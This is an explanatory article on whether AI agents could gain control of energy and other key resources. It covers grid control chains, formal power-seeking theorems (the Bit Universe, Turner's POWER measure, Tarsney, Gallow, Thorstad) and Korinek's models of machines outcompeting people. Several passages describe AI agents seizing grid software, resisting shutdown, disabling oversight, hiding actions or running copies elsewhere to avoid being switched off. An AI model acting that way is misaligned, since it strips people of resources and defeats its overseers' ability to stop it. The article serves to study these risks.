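# Control of energy and other key resources by AI agents, and the possibility of a single dominant AI

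## What it means for an AI agent to control energy

AI agents would control energy if they, rather than people, decided who gets electricity and fuel, and for what purpose. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running software, spending money or operating equipment. For example, a system that watches electricity prices all night, buys power when it is cheap and starts a factory's machines to match is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers a question about those prices is not. As of December 2026, AI agents work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies but remain weaker at open-ended work whose results are hard to check.

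Energy is usually discussed together with other *key resources*, such as computing power, money, raw materials, land and the machines that turn these into one another. Control of one resource can lead to control of the rest. For example, money can buy power stations to run computer chips, and the work those chips do can earn more money. Whether AI agents themselves could gain control of these resources is a separate question from whether the people who own or direct AI could, though the two are easily confused.

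### Energy and its units

In *Energy and civilization*, Vaclav Smil calls energy "the only universal currency". Lifting a crate, smelting steel and growing wheat all require it, and so does computation on any machine now in service. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that computation unavoidably dissipates energy. Erasing a single bit of information takes at least k_BT ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature at which the machine runs. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports that modern computers use many orders of magnitude more than this in each logical operation. A "reversible" computer, which never erases anything, could in principle run on almost no energy, but practical limitations prevent this.

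A person or program that decides where energy goes limits what everyone else can do, including other AI agents. Controlling energy is not enough by itself, because computation also requires chips.

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and its unit is the watt, one joule per second. A set of physics lecture notes, UC San Diego's *The Human Machine* (2016), converts a diet of 2,000 to 3,000 kilocalories a day into 100 to 150 watts, about 20 of them for the brain. The textbook site Texas Gateway gives 85 watts for a body at rest. At a round 100 watts, a human body uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. A kilowatt-hour is the energy that a thousand watts deliver in one hour. A gigawatt is a billion watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre (a building or group of buildings full of computers) draws as much power as ten million human bodies and uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. Epoch AI's *Largest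 AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts (millions of watts) of computing equipment, compared with the city of San Diego's average of about 800 megawatts.

The comparison to ten million bodies covers only the energy people get from food. People also burn fuel to heat houses, move goods and run factories. Historians use *energy capture* to mean all the energy a society takes from its environment, usually given per person per day. Economists call an input to production a *fixed factor* if its supply cannot increase, or can increase only slowly. Land is one example, and some models treat energy as another. If energy is a fixed factor, people must do without any kilowatt-hour used for an AI agent's purposes, but they may not have to if people and machines can keep building power stations.

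### From fuel to computation

Power plants turn fuel or sunlight into electricity, which travels over the grid to computers in data centres. Somebody can cut the flow at each stage. A gas pipeline's operator can stop a gas-fired plant by closing a valve. Nobody can withhold sunlight, so control over a solar farm's supply belongs to whoever holds the land and the panels.

The owner of a power plant can shut it down, within limits that governments set. In the United States, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy temporarily direct the electricity system in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) traces this authority to 1935. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) includes an order that required two units of Constellation Energy's Eddystone power station in Pennsylvania to remain available from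 23 August to 20 November 2026, so the company could not close them during that period.

The organisation that runs the grid between power plants and customers may own none of it. In much of the United States, regional transmission organisations run the grid, and according to LibreTexts they own no generators, power lines or other equipment. One of them, PJM Interconnection, covers a region that stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and down to North Carolina. *Replacing the Utility Transmission Syndicates Control* (2025) counts more than 65 million people, 1,400 power plants and nearly 90,000 miles of transmission lines in that region. Under the federal rule, *Regional Transmission Organizations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, such an organisation has the right to order any connected generator to change its output when reliability requires it, and it alone can accept or refuse requests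 to send power over the lines it operates.

When electricity runs short, grid companies also cut off some customers to keep supplying the rest, a step engineers call load shedding. Utility Dive reported that a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires large non-critical users, including data centres, to accept these cuts. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes a "kill switch" that lets the grid operator disconnect them remotely.

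Cutting grid power does not always stop a data centre's computers, because many data centres have their own generators. On 22 July 2026, according to PJM (2026), a routine disturbance on the transmission lines led data centres drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts to switch without warning from the grid to on-site power. It was the largest transfer of its kind in PJM's history, and it disturbed voltage and frequency well beyond the area where it began. PJM treats the event as a threat to reliability and has proposed rules to keep large computing sites connected through such disturbances. The event also matters for control, because a grid operator could not have stopped these computers by cutting grid power while they were running on local generation.

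The US Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) authorised PJM to make data centres and other large sites run their backup generators as a last resort before load shedding. It was issued on 3 July during hot weather and exempted generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centres, water works and gas pipelines, among others. The exemption probably covers pipelines because some need electricity to deliver gas to power stations, which would make gas and electricity supplies partly dependent on each other. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported another order on backup power in October.

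Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) draws on more than 350 announced projects of over 100 megawatts each. The developers of the largest AI campuses among them plan to build and operate their own off-grid power. Each developer would then control the power plant, the wires and the computers, and outsiders could exert control only through the fuel supply and the law.

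At the end of the chain, whoever administers the computers can stop a program with a command, without cutting the power. That person may not work for the building's owner. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the data centre Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. This chain seems to give people an advantage, because one working switch anywhere along it is enough to stop a program that depends on it. The advantage is smaller if the program has copies running in other data centres, on other grids.

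### Use, operation, ownership and control

*Control* of a resource is the practical ability to decide how it is used and to stop others from changing that decision, regardless of who legally owns it. Control is different from use (consuming energy), operation (running equipment from minute to minute) and ownership (holding legal title).

A data centre that draws its power from the grid uses a great deal of electricity but does not control any of it. The AI systems running on its chips are even further from controlling it, since a language model uses electricity for every word it produces but does not decide where that electricity comes from. Statistics on AI's electricity consumption therefore measure use, and even high figures are not evidence that any AI agent controls energy. By contrast, a scheduling program in a grid control room may run on a single rack of computers yet direct gigawatts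 of other people's power.

If an engineer can overrule such a program, and has the knowledge and time to do so, the engineer controls the power and the program merely operates the equipment. In practice, control has several layers. PJM directs plants that it does not own. The Code of Federal Regulations requires it to stay independent of every company with a commercial stake in its decisions, and bars its employees from having a financial interest in any of those companies. Above PJM, the Secretary of Energy can issue orders in an emergency. So PJM controls what the plants do over the next few minutes, and the government, if it insists, controls what they do over the next few months. An AI agent that took over PJM's dispatching would gain PJM's short-term control, but who controlled the plants over the following months would depend on whether anyone could still make the agent obey.

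### Three routes to control

People can give an AI agent control, the agent can acquire it by lawful exchange, or the agent can take it without consent.

Delegating control to AI agents is already common on a small scale. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer to a system of the authority to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. If an electricity company delegates the scheduling of its plants and batteries to an agent, the company is still in control. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an analysis of agents that act through people's accounts on digital platforms, describes the authority a user lends to an agent as limited in scope, derived from the user and revocable. The company starts to lose control when it keeps the formal right to revoke that authority but can't do so in practice, for example because the staff who once did the scheduling have left and switching off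 the agent would cause blackouts.

An AI agent can also gain a milder form of control without departing from its instructions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who rely on automated suggestions tend to accept them without further scrutiny. An organisation may also keep a human expert in the chain merely to take the blame. The large-scale result is called *gradual disempowerment*, a loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

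*Accumulation* means acquiring control by lawful exchange. If an agent traded electricity well and its owners let it reinvest the profit, it could buy battery sites and then solar farms until it decided how a large part of a region's electricity was used. This could happen without anyone planning it. Whether the agent could legally own these assets matters less than it may seem, because an agent can direct a company's assets without owning them.

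*Seizure* means taking control without consent, as when an agent breaks into the software that runs a set of substations and locks the engineers out. Such an agent need not be *misaligned*, that is, pursuing goals that conflict with what the people responsible for it want, although it is usually assumed to be. A government could order an agent to attack an enemy's grid, in which case the agent would be doing what its operators wanted and they would gain control. Delegation and accumulation do not require misalignment either.

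The standard explanation for why an agent would seek energy without being asked is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, including gathering resources. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) expects that an AI with a neutral goal, such as making a lot of money, would seek power along the way, much as profit-seeking corporations do. Aguirre also points to tests in which AI systems tried to disable oversight or avoid being shut down. Those tests are evidence about whether AI would resist control, but only indirect evidence about whether it would gather energy. Aguirre expects people to grant AI some control and AI to take the rest.

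### One power or several, agents or owners

If AI agents gained control of key resources, that control could be spread among many agents or held by one. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the name *singleton* to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. An AI agent that controlled only one country's grid would fall far short of this. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human, but it could also be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

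The alternative is a *multipolar outcome*, a lasting situation in which several powers, human or AI, hold one another in check. It might end if one power gained a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals if it chose. Aguirre grants that such a lead is possible in principle but scorns the idea that the leader could just grow rich enough to buy the other companies or countries. Aguirre expects rival governments to turn to sabotage or war before they let anyone get that far ahead.

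Bostrom's definition doesn't specify who or what the single agency is. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) focuses on the human elite that will emerge from the AI revolution with new forms of power, and asks "who controls those who control the AI". In Carvalho's scenario, a few AI companies absorb much of the world economy, including energy, which could happen without any machine rebelling. Aguirre also considers concentration in a handful of companies a danger, but doubts that anyone could keep control of AI that capable. If no one could, the companies' owners would lose out along with everyone else.

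An AI agent that controls energy and a company that controls it through AI can look alike from outside. In both cases, the company's data centres grow, its agents buy and direct more power, and fewer people decide where the remaining power goes. *Delegation Rights* describes an agent with delegated authority as the user's representative, not as a new account owner. Every contract and every instruction to a power plant therefore carries the company's name, so these records don't show whether its directors made a decision or approved something they no longer understood. Directors may also have reasons to blame the system for their own choices.

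The two cases can be told apart only when the directors and the agent conflict, for example if the directors ordered it to give up a power plant on which its plans depended. As long as their wishes and its plans coincide, nobody finds out whether it would comply. The distinction still affects which remedies would work. Carvalho relies heavily on competition policy, which restrains owners but might do nothing about an agent that no owner can overrule. Aguirre wants hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, which would limit AI systems regardless of who was giving the orders.

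## Why an agent with almost any goal might gather energy: the formal models

An AI agent might gather energy because energy would help it reach almost any goal. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have reasons to keep themselves running, preserve their current goals and amass resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". For example, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips would make fewer of them if somebody destroyed it or cut off its electricity. If it could predict how many paperclips each possible action would produce, it would have a reason to protect itself and its electricity supply, even without fearing death or liking power.

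In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) recast the argument as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival and resources because these would help with a wide range of final goals. Bostrom pairs this with the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If both theses are true, a very intelligent machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would not outgrow that goal and would have a reason to acquire power stations.

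Bostrom argues that an AI might keep gathering energy and matter because it would nearly always have some further use for them, such as faster computation, backup systems or defences. It could have these reasons without caring about status, which is often why people pile up wealth. Even an agent with the goal of making just 32 paperclips could use more energy to check repeatedly that there really were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue as long as nothing else it could do had a higher expected value. Bostrom also expects gathering resources to become much easier as technology improves, since one self-copying space probe could eventually settle many star systems.

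Bostrom allows that gathering resources such as energy may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it, or for one whose rivals are about as powerful as it is. He also says that nobody yet fully understands how rivals would change an agent's reasons for gathering resources. Several researchers have since tried to state the argument mathematically, which makes its assumptions easier to see.

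### Regions, resources and the cheap lunch

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe of n regions. Region i has a state s_i, and at each time step the agent chooses an action a_i there. The region's next state depends only on its current state and that action, so events in one region never directly change another.

The regions are connected only through the agent's pool of resources. At each step the agent divides the pool among the regions, and what it allocates to a region determines which actions it can take there. Each action may use up resources, give them back or produce new ones. A resource can be energy, matter or a technology, such as a machine that turns one resource into another.

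The agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Its total utility is the sum of its utilities for the separate regions:

U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

The agent follows a strategy whose final state has the highest U of any available to it. It is *indifferent* to a region if its utility for that region is the same whatever happens there. Suppose people live in region h. An agent indifferent to h has nothing against them, but their fate does not change its total utility.

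A *cheap lunch* is a course of action in one region that gives back everything it uses and at some point produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels take energy to make and later repay it. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that requires no resources to begin with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about them:

- Theorem 1: Suppose the agent has an optimal strategy b, and there is a cheap lunch in h that needs only resources b leaves idle. If the agent is indifferent to h, at least one optimal strategy takes resources from h.
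- Theorem 2: Let u be the highest utility the agent can reach outside h without taking anything from h. Suppose a cheap lunch in h would pay for a strategy b outside h with U(b) > u. If the agent is indifferent to h, every optimal strategy takes resources from h.
- Theorem 3: Let Δu_h be the difference between the agent's utility for the best state of h and for the worst. If U(b) > u + Δu_h, every optimal strategy takes resources from h even though the agent is not indifferent to it.

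In the proof of Theorem 1, adding the cheap lunch to b changes nothing in the other regions, and the agent is indifferent to what happens in h, so the combined strategy scores exactly as well as b. This shows only that the agent might take the resources, since leaving h alone could be just as good. Theorem 2 shows that leaving h alone is worse, because any strategy that takes nothing from h reaches at most u elsewhere, and the agent can do better.

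Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious to find the theorems trivial. The theorems add a list of conditions. Taking the resources in the human region must yield at least as much as it uses up, the resources must be useful elsewhere, and the agent must care less about the human region than about what it stands to gain.

### The Bit Universe

A toy example in the same paper, the Bit Universe, treats each region as a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and turns the bit into X permanently. Flipping a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, uses one unit of energy. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of the number of 1s in each region.

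Suppose the human region is 1010, the agent's own region is 0000, and the agent starts with no energy. Its own region has a weight of 1 and the human region a weight of 0. If the agent leaves the human region alone, it must burn its own bits for energy. Its best plan is then to burn two of them and use the energy to flip the other two, which leaves XX11, worth 2. If it burns the four human bits instead, it gains four units of energy and flips all its own bits to reach 1111, worth 4, while the human region becomes XXXX. Burning is a free lunch here, so Theorem 2 applies, with u = 2 and U(b) = 4. The human 1s and 0s yield the same energy, so how people had arranged them doesn't affect their value as fuel.

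The outcome changes if the agent gives the human region some weight. Let w be the value to the agent of each 1 in that region. Under the same rules, its best plan is as follows:

| Weight w on the human region | Human region ends as | Agent's region ends as | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than ½ | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| Between ½ and 1 | 1X1X | X111 | 3 + 2w |
| More than 1 | 1111 | XXX1 | 1 + 4w |

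Theorem 3 gives the first threshold, w = 1/2. The agent's utility for the human region can range from 0 to 4w, so Δu_h = 4w, and 4 exceeds 2 + 4w only if w is less than 1/2. For weights between 1/2 and 1, the agent spares the human 1s but still burns the 0s. Above 1, it burns its own bits to fill the human region with 1s.

The agent changes the original pattern, 1010, at every weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that real agents of this kind would likewise either strip a region of its resources or remake it. Because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, people would be unlikely to get the arrangement they wanted.

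Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the weights presumably come from the agent's designers, who could easily give the human region a large weight. The agent would then move resources into that region rather than out of it. The bottom row of the table shows this effect. But people who valued the pattern 1010 would get 1111, so a large weight protects them only if the agent is counting what they value.

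Thorstad also suggests methods that rely less on a correct count. For example, an agent could estimate the probability that people would judge an act not morally catastrophic, and exclude any act whose probability fell below a threshold. The theorems don't show whether engineers could make such estimates reliable in a system far more capable than themselves.

The weights also determine who gains. The owners of an agent might give their own region a high weight and everyone else's a weight of zero. The agent would burn the same bits as before, but its owners would benefit, as they intended. Nothing in the mathematics distinguishes this case from one in which the agent acts against its owners' wishes.

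### Trade, sunlight and the rest of space

In this model, the agent chooses between trading with people and stealing from them according to which yields more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to expect cooperation only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage would take what it could use, unless its utility function gave it a reason not to.

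They also estimate that each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. That is roughly 2.8 kilowatt-hours, slightly more than a human body uses in a day. A one-gigawatt data centre would need all the sunlight that falls on about nine square kilometres, before any losses in the solar panels. They put the chemical energy in the plants and other living matter on an average square metre at on the order of 10⁸ joules. This is a one-off stock of about 28 kilowatt-hours, equal to ten days of sunlight. An agent that planned years ahead would therefore value land much more for its sunlight than for its biomass.

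The physicist Frank Tipler has suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that space may hold far more energy than Earth and that computers may be easier to run there, but they reply that an agent could take Earth's energy as well. Anyone arguing that it would spare Earth would have to show that stripping the biosphere uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that hard to believe, given how readily people have drawn a surplus from the biosphere.

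This reply depends partly on the model's simplifying assumption that the agent can act in every region at every step. A real agent would have a limited number of machines, and any machine it used on Earth would be unavailable elsewhere. But this limit does not obviously protect people, because it gives the agent a reason to start with the energy that is easiest to reach, which is probably on Earth if the agent starts there.

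### Keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They did not assume separate regions or a particular kind of goal. The agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward.

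Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over where it starts. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

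In their main illustration, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down permanently. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent can get only one reward, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. In the right-hand room it can stay in the better of two states, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must return to it after each visit to the other, so its power is about 7/12 when γ is close to 1.

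The general theorems compare two states where one state's options include a copy of the other's, after the states are relabelled. Turner and colleagues proved that the state with more options has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. They also proved that moving towards the larger of two sets of destinations is at least as likely to be optimal under most shufflings, provided neither set can be reached any other way. If shutdown is a dead end, most reward functions therefore favour avoiding it.

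The theorems are about an agent's options and do not directly concern energy. They would apply to energy if an agent with full batteries could do everything that an agent with empty ones could, and more. But filling batteries takes time, during which other options may disappear, and other agents may want the same electricity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that an optimal agent would usually gather resources at other agents' expense if it valued later rewards almost as much as earlier ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes this passage and looks for an argument connecting it to the theorems, but finds none that works.

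Thorstad also objects to counting options. Suppose that, instead of a single shutdown state, designers gave the agent "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that it could never leave. In each state it might just count sheep. Because Dreamland has so many states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If that is right, designers have an easy way to keep an agent out of trouble. If it is wrong, because a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then shutdown being only one state is little reason to expect an agent to avoid it.

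Thorstad's objection is strong against conclusions based only on the number of states. It is weaker against the claim that agents would want energy, which does not depend on counting. Most people who want energy want a better chance of getting something in particular, rather than a longer list of possible futures.

### When more power predicts a choice

A later model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney is closer to this idea. His paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, meaning a probability for every possible outcome. At a point t in the tree, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries, L(t).

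Tarsney then asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. To represent this ignorance, the model draws the agent's utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome over any other and rules out no set of preferences, except complete indifference among all outcomes. The agent maximises its expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney's first three propositions compare two points, t_i and t_j, between which the agent must choose:

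- Proposition 1: If t_i offers every lottery that t_j does and some others, the agent is more likely to choose t_i, though this is not certain because the extra lotteries may be of no use to it.
- Proposition 2: If L(t_j) lies entirely in the interior of L(t_i), so that t_i extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent chooses t_i with probability 1.
- Proposition 3: If L(t_i) contains a copy of L(t_j) after a relabelling of the outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose t_i as t_j. It need not be more likely to do so, even if L(t_i) is strictly larger than the copy.

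Proposition 2 bears most directly on energy. Tarsney gives money, energy and computing power as examples of resources that might extend an agent's range in every direction, because they could improve its chances of achieving any goal. The proposition also implies that the agent would accept some loss or risk to get them. Tarsney admits that treating these resources as useful for every goal involves a good deal of idealisation. An agent whose goal was to keep a valley dark and silent, for example, would gain little from a power station in it.

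Real choices seldom satisfy the conditions of Propositions 1 and 2, because most actions close off some options. Money spent on a solar farm, for example, can't be spent on chips. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either eliminate one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one does best to eliminate the one it dislikes. An agent that likes only one outcome does better to raise the probability of that outcome, which would then be 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent it is, we cannot say which option gives it more power.

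Tarsney argues that the instrumental convergence thesis is most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most of these agents would be attracted to such power unless they already had very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. In a complex multipolar world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope for that much power, the thesis may be little help in predicting what an agent will do. The argument is therefore much stronger as a prediction about an agent already close to dominance than as an explanation of how an agent would get there.

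More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. With energy, this is possible only if the supply can meet everyone's demand.

### Having energy and going after it

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates: that resources would be valuable to an agent, and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is not trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and might well fail. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to hoard resources.

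Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random but reaches a less alarming result than Tarsney. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one example with three acts, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow finds two further biases, towards preserving the agent's present desires and towards acts that give it more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources.

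Much of the difference comes from what an agent can care about in each model. In Tarsney's model, an agent could reach the same final outcome whether or not it gathers energy, so gathering energy can add possible outcomes without removing any. Gallow's description of a possible world includes what the agent did along the way. Calculating pi without a break and calculating it after a pause to build power stations are then different worlds, and an agent might prefer the first. A plan that begins with gathering energy can therefore never lead to the same outcomes as a plan that doesn't, so Tarsney's first two propositions no longer apply.

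Tarsney's model better fits an agent whose owners judge it only by the profit in its account at the end of the year, while Gallow's better fits one trained to follow procedures or to care how it gets its results.

A common reply to Gallow is that we should compare long series of decisions, not single acts. Over such a series, most randomly chosen desires might favour gathering resources early and spending them later, even if no single plan was more likely than another. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow was not at all confident about what agents with random desires would do in such a case. This leaves open the case that matters most for energy, where an agent invests for years before it uses what it has built.

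Thorstad adds that even an agent that pursues resources may not pursue them very far. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Showing that AI agents would disempower humanity would require showing that they would pursue power almost regardless of the harm to people. An agent that bought somewhat more electricity than its task required would confirm that agents sometimes gather energy, but it would be nowhere near controlling a grid.

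This fairly describes what the theorems leave out. It does not show that the danger is small, because an agent that cared only a little about people would behave like the one in the top row of the Bit Universe table. Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to give AI systems the right goals, but points out that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

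### What the results assume

More energy cannot make an agent worse off if it costs nothing to acquire and nobody reacts. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state the condition formally. Let Π₁ be the set of policies an agent can follow now, and Π₂ the set it could follow with more resources. If Π₂ includes everything in Π₁, and the old policies keep their value and cost nothing extra to keep, then

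sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

where V(π) is the expected value of policy π and "sup" is the highest value the agent can attain or approach. The two sides may be equal, in which case the extra resources are useless. In practice, acquiring resources takes time, changes the agent's surroundings and may provoke a response, so the old policies may not keep their value.

The people in the Bit Universe never respond. Suppose instead that, with probability p, they switch the agent off after it burns their bits but before it can use the energy. In the original example, with a weight of zero on the human region, burning all four human bits would then be worth 4(1 − p) on average. Leaving people alone would still be worth 2, so burning the bits would be the better choice only if p were less than one half. p would be smaller for an agent that could hide its actions or act faster than people could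 react. In the real world, owners, grid companies and governments can cut an AI system's power, although backup generators and copies in other data centres make this harder.

Real regions are not independent either. The disturbance on PJM's lines in July 2026 affected voltage and frequency far from where it began, and a power station's fumes spread beyond its owner's land. An agent could therefore harm people without taking anything from the place where they live. But the connections between regions could protect people too, because an agent whose power stations depended on human engineers and human-run factories would lose energy if it took the energy those people needed. That protection would weaken as machines took over the work.

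The models also assume an agent that maximises. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that literally maximising expected utility is impossible in any realistic environment, and that their model cannot show when a more limited agent would start to behave this way. They are confident only that a sufficiently powerful system that came close to maximising would probably strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems about optimal policies and left extending them to trained systems for future work.

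Present AI systems do not clearly fit this description. A language model's behaviour comes from training on text and feedback, not from a utility function over states of the world that someone has written into it, and its user usually supplies the task in words. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused, saying that this would cause unnecessary harm. This suggests that a language model need not follow a badly worded goal to its extreme, but what a model writes in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do with a power station. Experiments that give agents real or simulated resources test this more directly.

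Some agents may fit the formal models better than a chatbot does. If an electricity company trained an agent purely to maximise trading profit, every additional profitable kilowatt-hour would improve the agent's score. But Sienicki and Sienicki caution that training a system with a reward does not show that it will try to maximise that reward once it is in use.

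## Economic models of people and AI agents competing for energy

An AI agent that had a use for more energy could get it without stealing it, by earning money and paying more for electricity than people could afford. Economists have modelled how AI agents might accumulate energy this way, and their conclusions depend heavily on whether the supply of energy can grow as fast as demand and on who owns the energy.

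### Outbidding people for electricity

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 units of energy are for sale and buyers get shares in proportion to what they spend. People's spending stays at 100, while AI agents' spending rises from 10 to 900.

| AI agents' spending | Energy supply | Price per unit | People's energy | AI agents' energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.10 | 91 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
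| 900 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 900 |

By the third row, people have lost almost 90% of their energy, although nobody has broken a law and people are spending as much as before. In the last row, the energy supply has grown tenfold. AI agents still use 90% of it, but people have slightly more energy than they started with.

The illustration leaves out who receives the money. The sellers' revenue rises from 110 in the first row to 1,000 in the third. If people own the power stations, they could use that revenue to buy the energy back, or decline to sell it. The illustration also doesn't explain how AI agents came to have 900 to spend. A model by the economist Anton Korinek covers both points.

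### Treating people and machines alike

Economists usually treat people as agents with preferences, and machines as objects that people own. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats both as entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that supply services in return. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. Total output Y is

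Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

Here Lʰ and Lᵐ are the amounts of human and machine labour, Aʰ and Aᵐ are their productivities, and T is a fixed factor, for which Korinek's examples are land and energy. People and machines absorb the whole output between them:

Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y

Each group grows if it absorbs more than its subsistence level and shrinks if it absorbs less. A machine's subsistence level is what it takes to keep it running and eventually replace it. The *absorption frontier* is the set of combinations of people and machines that the economy could support indefinitely.

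The shape of the frontier depends on how productive the machines are. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works through a case in which machines can do any job that people do:

Y = T^α (AʰLʰ + AᵐLᵐ)^(1−α)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of output that goes to the owners of T. Let sʰ and sᵐ be the subsistence levels of a person and a machine. Adding machines lets the economy support more people only if

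(1 − α) Aᵐ/sᵐ > Aʰ/sʰ

The ratio A/s measures what a worker produces relative to its upkeep. A machine that only matches a person's ratio does not benefit people, because each additional worker, human or machine, leaves the others with less land or energy to work with. For people to benefit, the machine's ratio must be higher than a person's by a factor of 1/(1 − α).

For an illustration, set α to 1/2 and set T, both productivities and a person's upkeep to 1, counting people in some large unit such as a billion. Without machines, the economy supports exactly one unit of people. If a machine's upkeep is also 1, the economy supports one unit of people and machines together, so each machine displaces a person. If a machine's upkeep is only 1/4, the economy could settle at any of these points, among others:

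| Machines | People | Output | Share of T that people own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | All |
| 2.67 | 1.33 | 2 | All |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 5/9 |
| 16 | 0 | 4 | None |

Korinek calls the second row the Malthusian maximum for humans. The machines earn just enough for their upkeep, while people collect their own wages and all the income from T. One could describe the machines as owned by people or, as Korinek also puts it, as "emancipated but broke". In the third row, there are no more people than there would be without machines, and in the fourth there are no people.

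The technology is the same in every row, but ownership of the fixed factor changes between the second row and the fourth. A person's upkeep is 1, while the wage is 1/4 in the second row and even lower in the next two, so people in this economy can't live on wages alone and survive by owning land or energy.

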